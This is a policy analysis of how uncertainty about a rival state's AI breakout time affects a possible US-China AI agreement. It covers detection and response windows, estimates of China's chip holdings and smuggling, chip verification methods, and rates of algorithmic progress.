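# Uncertainty about a rival state's AI breakout time and worst-case planning

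## Breakout time and the argument that not knowing it undermines an agreement

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a capability that an agreement forbids, starting from its decision to violate the agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The idea also applies to an agreement between rival powers to limit artificial intelligence, because a government that gives up the right to build some very capable system will want to know how long it would have if the other side cheated.

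A rival's breakout time is hard to know for AI. The main inputs are specialised chips, which a state can hide, and training methods, which may exist only in one research team's private code. There are also no past violations to study, since no treaty limiting advanced AI exists. This raises the worry that doubt about a rival's breakout time could by itself wreck an agreement, even one that both governments would rather keep.

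### Detection, response and the time between them

Breakout time matters only in relation to detection time and response time. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until another party finds it and is confident of the finding. Response time is how long that party then needs to remove the violator's advantage, for instance by restarting its own programme or forcing the violator to stop. The response window is breakout time (B) minus response time (R). A response comes in time if detection time (D) fits within this window, so that D ≤ B − R.

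Suppose State A starts a covert project, meaning a secret AI development effort in breach of the agreement, on the day it decides to cheat. Its breakout time is twelve months. State B takes six months to find the project and four to respond. (The numbers are invented.)

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A decides to violate and starts the covert project |
| 6 | State B finds the project and is confident of the finding |
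| 8 | The response window closes |
| 10 | State B's response takes effect |
| 12 | State A would have reached the forbidden capability |

State B has two months to spare. If the breakout time is nine months instead, the window closes in month five. State B still finds the project in month six, so its response takes effect a month after State A has finished, even though the inspectors did equally well in both cases. At a breakout time of four months, the window is zero and no inspection, however quick, can help. An estimate of "between four months and two years" therefore includes breakout times at which inspectors can comfortably protect the agreement and others at which they cannot protect it at all.

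Real cases would be messier than the table. State B might notice an odd power draw in month two and spend the next four months arguing about what it means, which is why the definition of detection time includes confidence. Treaty drafters can shorten that argument. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, that a party's refusal to cooperate with verification could count as a sign of violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. A state can also do much lawful preparation before it decides anything, by buying permitted chips and keeping a strong research team together, so its breakout time starts later and is shorter.

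### The choice of endpoint

Breakout time is measured to a defined endpoint, which the drafters of an AI agreement would have to choose. One option is to forbid training runs above a certain size. Breakout time would then be fairly simple to calculate. A run that takes ten months on 10,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) would take about five months on 20,000, not counting the time needed to assemble the chips and get them working together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, calls training computation a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do in its *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements.

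The imperfection matters because methods improve, and this algorithmic progress lets the same computation yield a more capable model. If the agreement instead forbids a level of capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, new methods that halve the computation required also roughly halve the training time. The time to reach a limit on training size doesn't change, because that limit counts operations, but a run just below the limit now produces a more dangerous model than the drafters had in mind. Baker and colleagues make the general point that verifying a technical rule leaves open whether the rule addresses the worry behind it.

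A capability limit has its own weakness because someone must measure the capability. MIRI judges that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Two governments could agree on the limit and still disagree about whether a given model had exceeded it.

The agreement might also forbid automated AI research, meaning a system that can improve AI with little or no human help. Progress toward such a system accelerates because each better model speeds up work on the next. The breakout time depends on how strong that feedback is and on how capable the models are that the agreement lets everyone keep at the start. Two analysts who estimate three months and two years for the same country may have different endpoints in mind, even if they agree about the country itself.

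### What the rival has, how fast it could move, what it intends

A government that does not know its rival's breakout time may lack different kinds of knowledge. It may not know how many chips the rival has, which buildings they are in, or what unreleased models and unpublished methods the rival has. These things already exist, and in principle someone could count or copy most of them. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking a state's declared uses of computing power and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes showing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

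Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on external devices that would tap network traffic or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but they expect the chip-based and device-based layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a covert project needs and how loyal those people are.

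Even with a perfect inventory, inspectors would not know how fast a rival could break out. A training run may fail, a method that worked on a small model may not work on a large one, and a state that has scattered its chips to hide them may find them hard to use together. The rival's own engineers may not know how long a breakout would take, and a spy who read all their files would learn only their guess.

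Even an exact breakout time would not show whether a state will ever decide to violate an agreement, because breakout time is measured from that decision. A state may remain three months from a forbidden capability for decades without pursuing it. It may also change its mind when its leader changes, and counting its chips would not reveal that in advance.

A planner can easily make pessimistic assumptions about a rival's chip holdings, its speed and its intention to cheat all at once without noticing. If each assumption has a one in ten chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is one in a thousand. They are probably not independent, because a state that means to cheat is more likely than others to have hidden chips and to have practised using them. The combination is therefore more likely than one in a thousand, but nobody can say with authority how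 much more likely.

### Risk and uncertainty

Economists, following Frank Knight, distinguish risk from uncertainty. A fire insurer faces risk because it can use long records to estimate what proportion of houses will burn, even though it does not know which ones. Under uncertainty, there is no such estimate that people agree on. A rival's AI breakout time is mostly a case of uncertainty. An analyst can write down a probability distribution for it, but another competent analyst may write down a very different one, and there are no past breakouts to test them against.

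The distinction affects what a cautious government should do. Suppose a hedge, such as a reserve programme it could restart quickly, costs 1 unit, and being caught without one causes a loss of 50. Hedging is worthwhile if the chance of a fast breakout is greater than 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. If officials agree that the chance is half a per cent, even a government that greatly fears the outcome could decide not to hedge. Without an agreed estimate, an official who puts the chance at half a per cent cannot refute a colleague who puts it at 10 per cent.

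Worst-case planning is one way to avoid that quarrel. It means choosing policy as if the rival had the shortest breakout time considered plausible, whatever its probability. Planners then don't have to defend a single estimate, but they still have to judge probability when they decide which breakout times are plausible. They cannot avoid this by using the shortest conceivable time, because that is zero, since the rival might have finished in secret already, and no agreement could survive planning against that.

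### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the case that uncertainty about breakout time undermines an agreement runs as follows.

1. A state cannot pin down its rival's breakout time.
2. Wrongly believing that the time is long costs far more than wrongly believing that it is short.
3. States therefore plan against the shortest time they find plausible.
4. Such planning leads them to hedge, to arm, or to leave the agreement.
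5. The rival sees this and does the same.

If all five hold, the agreement comes apart although neither party wanted to break it.

Estimates of AI inputs, and the record of what intelligence services got right and wrong about earlier weapons programmes, directly test the first premise. There is good reason to accept it in some form. MIRI notes that monitoring by indirect signs, such as power draw, is hard to secure against a determined cheat, given likely advances in algorithms and in spreading training across many sites. Talks may reduce the uncertainty a little. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported the view of former American officials that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But the premise as it stands is too weak to support the argument, which needs a range of plausible breakout times whose short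 end is less than detection and response time combined. If the range ran from three years to six, and detection and response together took eighteen months, the uncertainty would be large but harmless.

The sources differ on the second premise. Baker and colleagues observe that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, which might be permanent if advanced AI confers decisive power. But excessive fear also does harm, because the agreement is lost along with whatever protection it gave. MIRI holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. A government that believed this would consider losing the race and restarting it about equally bad. How much worse one error is than the other therefore depends on what leaders think the agreement is for. Past cases in which states were harmed by either kind of error are relevant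 evidence, as are models that assign a loss to each.

The third premise is about how states actually plan, and most of the historical evidence on it comes from the Cold War. Probability methods are also relevant, because planners who can use them have less reason to assume the worst case.

The fourth premise conflates hedging with leaving an agreement. A state can hedge inside an agreement by keeping researchers on permitted work, and this may make the agreement safer if it shortens response time. If governments have signed and kept arms agreements despite serious doubts, that would count heavily against any claim that doubt leads to exit. However, Baker and colleagues cite signs that lawmakers in both the United States and China were backing away from stricter AI rules to avoid falling behind. This is evidence that the motive exists, but it comes from a time with no agreement in force, so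 it cannot show that the motive would defeat one.

On the fifth, theories of conflict and formal models of an AI pause are most useful, because the outcome depends on how strongly each state reacts, and "the rival does the same" doesn't specify that. If each state responds to a rival's new preparations with half as much of its own, the total levels off at twice the first step. If each responds with at least as much as it sees, the total grows without limit.

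### The United States and China in December 2026

No published agreement between the two countries caps the capability of AI systems, the computation used to train them, or the chips either side may hold. Because no endpoint is forbidden yet, there is strictly speaking no breakout time to estimate. The two governments do have a dialogue and a plan for a communication channel.

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing reported by the state media outlet Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month led to the announcement of a channel for AI incidents and further talks on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"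 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said what it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

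Specialists have modest expectations for the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Such a channel would help with accidents that a government wants to disclose, but a government running a covert project would have no reason to use it.

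In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. This is more relevant to breakout time, since shared testing methods might eventually help each side interpret the other's results.

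Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also describes.

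The next session of the AI dialogue was confirmed for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether it took place remains unconfirmed.

Competition over chips has continued alongside the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Beijing objected. Military contacts have gone better. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. It also reports that a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year was days away at the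 start of December.

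## Estimates of a rival's hidden chips

Nobody outside China has a full count of the AI chips in the country. A foreign government trying to estimate China's breakout time would have to add up the chips bought legally, made in Chinese factories and smuggled in, then subtract those that have worn out. It would also have to count the chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres, which add computing power without entering the country.

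ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, does this calculation in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The figures are all in H100-equivalents and run to about the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
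| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimate of legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China. Estimates of domestic output rely mostly on company reports, and it is still unclear whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds. ChinaTalk estimated the number of smuggled and rented chips using simulations based on scattered press reports.

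Converting all chips to H100-equivalents introduces another error because it accounts only for peak arithmetic speed. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules, and these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The low figure suits an agreement that limits training, but it would mislead a government worried about how many AI systems a rival could have doing research at once.

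The range for the total may also be too wide. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, which almost exactly matches the published range. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude, so a somewhat wider range than that may be wise. But a planner who takes 4.8 million as the worst case is assuming that all four estimates' worst cases occur together.

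ChinaTalk's estimate does not subtract chips that have burnt out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that about 5 per cent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year under heavy use. It also cited a study of an older supercomputer that found an annual rate of about 28 per cent. Over three years, a stock would lose 14 per cent of its chips at the lower rate and 63 per cent at the higher. Smuggled chips may fare worse, since Nvidia would not service them.

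### Where the totals disagree

A companion article, ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, worked backwards from the computation that China's AI services and training runs would need. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives their joint result as 2.5 to 2.8 million. That is encouraging, but the demand-side estimate has weaknesses too. Business use is its largest item for running models, and the analyst put it at about 40 per cent of the American level even though companies in both countries disclose very little.

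*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises the organisation's customs and production data, which suggest that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total is higher, at 14 per cent of a world stock of 20 million, mostly because it includes rented chips located in other countries. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, or 9 per cent.

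Other figures differ because they measure something else. Epoch AI's tally of who owns the world's AI chips, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that their data on Chinese computing clusters, also from Epoch, cover only verified systems and give a lower bound. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 4.6 million AI chips in China and 14.3 million in the United States, regardless of quality.

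An official Chinese figure is also available second-hand, from a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article. The comment linked to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, but the commenter didn't specify whether these were 8-bit or 16-bit operations. The figure equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents if they were 8-bit, and about 1.6 million if they were 16-bit, which an H100 performs half as fast. If an agreement let each side choose the unit for declaring its computing power, the two sides could therefore disagree by a factor of two even if neither cheated.

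Analysts disagree about domestic production partly because they count different stages of manufacture. A finished AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory packaged beside them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of dies a year for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, if they devoted all their advanced capacity to it. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on production and expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* includes a scenario it calls very aggressive, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026.

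SemiAnalysis and Epoch could both be right, and a treaty inspector would need to know about the difference between their estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a later CNAS paper, cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 2 to 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about three-quarters of packaging attempts succeed, so these dies would yield 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 910Cs. A count of finished chips would miss dies stored in a warehouse until memory is available, but a state could assemble them later.

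Rented chips are the hardest to count. Some deals are public. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent contracted with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a Shanghai start-up used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. The cloud companies know what they rent to Chinese customers but don't publish it. The analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

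Chinese firms seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are practical because of delays in long-distance communication, but a run that stays inside one foreign data centre hardly depends on the distance to Beijing. The better reason to discount rented chips in a breakout estimate is that the host country can switch them off once it suspects a violation.

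### The smuggling simulations

CNAS had few smuggling cases to count, so it used a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values. A computer picks one value for each at random and multiplies them to get a total. CNAS ran its 2023 model 10 million times and used the spread of totals as its estimate. One of the model's two pathways covers chips that cloud companies outside China buy and then redirect. The median for that pathway was 18,000 chips a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1,600 to 200,000.

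The top of that interval is 125 times the bottom. Ten million runs cannot narrow it, because more runs only make the calculation of what the assumptions imply more precise. The interval is wide because the estimate multiplies several poorly known numbers: how many companies take part, how many chips each buys, and what share it passes on. If three such numbers are independent, each uncertain by a factor of 16, and vary symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 120. The factor would be 4,096 if all three hit their extremes together, but random draws seldom do that. The CNAS result has the expected shape, with a median about eleven times the bottom of the interval and a top about eleven times the median.

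Across both pathways, CNAS concluded in 2023 that a concerted effort could bring in from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. It gave a 50 per cent chance that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500. By 2025 journalists had found much larger sales than before, and Grunewald and Fist rebuilt the model around those sales. They gave most weight to a pathway of small vendors inside China, with 38 to 150 sellers each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For the cloud pathway, they assumed one to ten companies with 10,000 to 100,000 chips each, of which 40 to 99 per cent were redirected. They also allowed a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

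The new median for 2024 was 140,000 chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Across that range, smuggled chips would have supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year. The central estimate had risen elevenfold in less than two years, though the 2023 range was wide enough to include the new figure. Nobody has verified either estimate, but if the later one is nearer the truth, a government that had planned around the earlier central estimate of 12,500 would have prepared for too few chips, while one that had planned around the 2023 range would have allowed for it.

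Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed recent estimate, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods to estimate the total. The first took public allegations of diverted chips, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up to account for undiscovered cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second estimated how much Chinese resellers handle, giving a median of 700,000.

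The scaling step matters most for the first method. Epoch's text estimates that 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling has become public, with a median of about 25 per cent (a footnote gives 60 per cent as the upper end). No one has measured that share for chips, so Epoch relied partly on research into other offences, which found that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and about a third of corporate fraud.

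Epoch's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch thinks that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk's figure is sensitive to single news stories. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when American prosecutors charged people over an alleged scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro. The three sets of estimates overlap comfortably, but they share inputs, which weakens the support they give each other. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch's reseller method uses CNAS's ranges for vendors and sales, so a mistake in those would affect all three.

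### DeepSeek's chips

One company's chip stock isn't much easier to estimate than a national total, as shown by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models surprised American competitors in early 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek's parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. Grunewald and Fist write that DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Chinese firms could buy legally until October 2023. Neither fact establishes how many chips DeepSeek has today.

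In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, and Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of the training (The Jakarta Post, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, 2026). That could mean pre-training, the long first stage that uses most of the computation, or only the later stages, which use less.

A leaked transcript that emerged in July appears to record DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions, though Bloomberg had not verified it, according to Fortune (2026). In it, Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the Huawei chips as Ascend 950s. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes a fleet of 20,000 processors. If that figure includes the 16,000 from Huawei, DeepSeek has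 about 4,000 others, and if it covers only Nvidia chips, the company has about 36,000 in all. Huawei may also not have delivered all the chips it allocated.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether the reported numbers were technically plausible. He found that 16,000 Huawei chips could handle DeepSeek's current users and much of the later training, but he found no proof that V4 was pre-trained on them. Liang's four-to-one ratio holds for running models but not for training large ones, where one of Nvidia's best chips does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascends. The 16,000 chips are therefore equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia chips for running models, but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training large ones. Even with a verified count, a foreign analyst would be unsure by a factor of two or more about what DeepSeek could do with the chips.

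The people who know the most about a rival's chips also have reasons not to be fully candid. Huawei benefits if customers think its chips can train a leading model, and a founder raising money wants investors to think his supply is secure. A company holding restricted Nvidia chips would have good reason to hide them. A government gathering evidence on a rival would have to account for these incentives in every firm it studied.

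### Locating chips and data centres

Satellite images help most with large buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to its latest update in November 2026. Analysts judged that buildings had opened from signs such as cars parked in front and a blur of colour over the cooling fans, which suggests that the blades are turning. They estimated from the cooling equipment that the site had 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. They then used the type of chip they believed the site used to estimate its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The images show where the site is and roughly when it opened, but the chip count depends on what Huawei has installed inside.

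Power limits how many chips can run at a known site. At Horinger's ratio of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a building with a 20-megawatt supply could run fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents if it used similar chips. But a supply of that size is ordinary for industry. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips use about 23 megawatts, roughly a seventh of Horinger's consumption. Measuring a site's power also requires identifying the site first.

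Trade records can reveal movements that images would not show. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. These records help narrow down the volume and route, but they rarely identify the final user, and they miss a lot. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its own findings from such documents "almost certainly understate" the diversion, because they cover six months of government records and only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

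Inspections can test whether chips are where the records place them. Epoch cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of roughly 50,000 doesn't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Inspectors don't need to visit every chip to find a gap that large. CNAS worked out how many random checks would be enough if every exported chip were in a registry. With S chips registered, N of them missing and a desired confidence of p, the number of checks is

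ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 chips are missing from a registry of a million, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of finding the chip in place. The chance of this happening 229 times in a row is 10 per cent, so 229 such results give 90 per cent confidence that fewer than 10,000 are missing. It takes about 2,300 checks to be equally confident that fewer than 1,000 are missing, and about 23,000 for fewer than 100.

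All of this applies only to registered chips. Suppose a state declares a million chips and keeps 50,000 more that it made at home and never listed. Inspectors could find every declared chip in place and learn nothing about the other 50,000, because they choose which chips to check from the declared list. To detect the unlisted chips, they would have to compare the declaration with independent evidence of how many chips the state ever had, such as factory output, memory purchases and old import records. (Inspectors had a similar task with South Africa's nuclear material.) The comparison is subject to all the errors in the national estimates, so the number of undeclared chips can be uncertain by hundreds of thousands even when the declared total is exact.

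### Large diversions and small remainders

These methods work best on large projects and recent shipments. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A covert project of that size would need about two-thirds of all the chips that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. If it used Huawei's chips, it would also draw more than two gigawatts. The world's chip supply also limits smuggling. Epoch estimates that five American companies hold 71 per cent of all AI computing power, which leaves about 6 million H100-equivalents for everyone else, including every lawful buyer in China. Recent shipments are easier to trace than old ones, because the sellers are still advertising and prosecutors who catch a repeat offender can work back through earlier sales.

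The margin of error in these estimates is large enough to hide a smaller project. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham thinks they were probably of the Ascend 910B class, which would make them equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, or 1 per cent of the stock inside China. The range of estimates for smuggled chips alone spans nearly 70 times that number. LongCat is well behind the best models, and Cunningham notes that a final training run may be a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model, so a serious covert project would need more chips or more time. But no method described here could exclude a hidden stock of 17,000 H100-equivalents by counting. If that many were enough to reach the capability an agreement forbids, the shortest estimate of breakout time would depend on chips that outsiders cannot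 rule out.

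## What outsiders can learn about a rival's algorithms and unreleased models

How much a state could achieve with a hidden stock of chips depends on its engineers' know-how, which is harder to estimate than the chips because it has no mass, draws no power and can be copied for free. If someone steals a method by copying it, the owner still has the original and may never notice the theft, whereas a stolen chip leaves a gap in someone's records.

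Much algorithmic knowledge is also simple enough to memorise. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to a scenario about a US–China agreement to slow AI development, gives this as the reason such secrets are so hard to keep. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* went further, claiming that anyone could pick up the leading American companies' secrets at a San Francisco party. That claim was polemical and not based on measurement, and the companies have had two years to improve their security. But a government assessing its rival still has to consider that any of its own side's discoveries may have leaked.

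Even a method's developers may not know how useful it will be at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Other ideas become useful only as models grow. Training a model to reason before it answers would probably have achieved little with one as small as GPT-2, but it became very important once models were larger. A spy who copied the idea early on could not have known that it would matter.

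### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls. A 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives a central estimate that it falls to a third each year, a threefold improvement. The paper covered only pre-training, for language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

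The 2024 paper's model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, one critic argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The assumption is a particular problem for anyone assessing a rival, because they want to know how one developer's methods differ from another's.

A later estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combines 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. It relates a model's capability C to its training computation F by

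C = k ln F + b,

where k is how strongly capability rises with computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6.

Because k is a divisor inside an exponential, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k from only three model families, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and progress of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and progress of 20 times a year. With statistical error included, the estimates ranged from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

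The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for catching up to a capability that somebody has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match such a capability falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the successive records, from 2023 to 2025, for the least computation used to reach that level. The median rate was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 57, which MIRI rounds to 60. Latecomers have an easier task because they know the capability is possible and can train on the better model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

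These results are fragile too, as rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the results relied on two models whose developers were widely thought to have wasted computation. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still argued that the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were nonetheless fairly close. The author had predicted a 20-fold fall in computation, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

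A newer estimate from Epoch AI is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. It covers all stages of training, but it is one researcher's best guess, and he says it might change from day to day.

To see what the spread does to breakout time, suppose that a covert project's chips would need 24 months to train a forbidden model with today's methods. If the project obtained every improvement made over the next year, the same run would then take:

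| Improvement in a year | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 3 times (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 8 months |
| 6 times (models at the frontier) | 4 months |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.4 months |
| 16 times (catch-up, median) | 1.5 months |
| 60 times (catch-up, weighted average) | 12 days |

The appropriate row depends on whether a developer has already built the model that the agreement forbids. If one has, a violator might learn from that model, so the catch-up rates apply. Otherwise there is nothing to distil, and the frontier rates are a better guide. All of these rates come from years of open competition. An agreement that restricted research would presumably lower them, but nobody has measured by how much.

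A small project might also gain less than the table implies. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate that new methods help more in larger training runs. On a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of the gain it measured at 2023 levels of computation came from replacing an older type of neural network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the results show that a modern Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older type at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

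But a hidden stock of 17,000 H100-equivalents, which chip counts cannot rule out, would not be small in this sense. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for a year, these chips would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the largest training runs had probably only recently passed 10^26. The experiments stopped at 10^18, so nobody has tested whether the pattern holds at the scale of these training runs.

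### Papers, released models and benchmark scores

Outsiders can learn something about a rival's methods from what its companies publish. Papers describe the techniques a company is willing to share. Released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, let anyone test the model and examine its design, but they don't include the training data or records of failed runs. Job advertisements show what a company is working on but give little evidence of whether the work is succeeding. Spending on data may be more informative. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

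Benchmark scores might reveal a sudden change in the pace of AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated progress doubling in speed and found that, with moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, and a government that treated a reported acceleration as proof of a violation would often be wrong. The method also requires scores, which a covert project would have no reason to publish.

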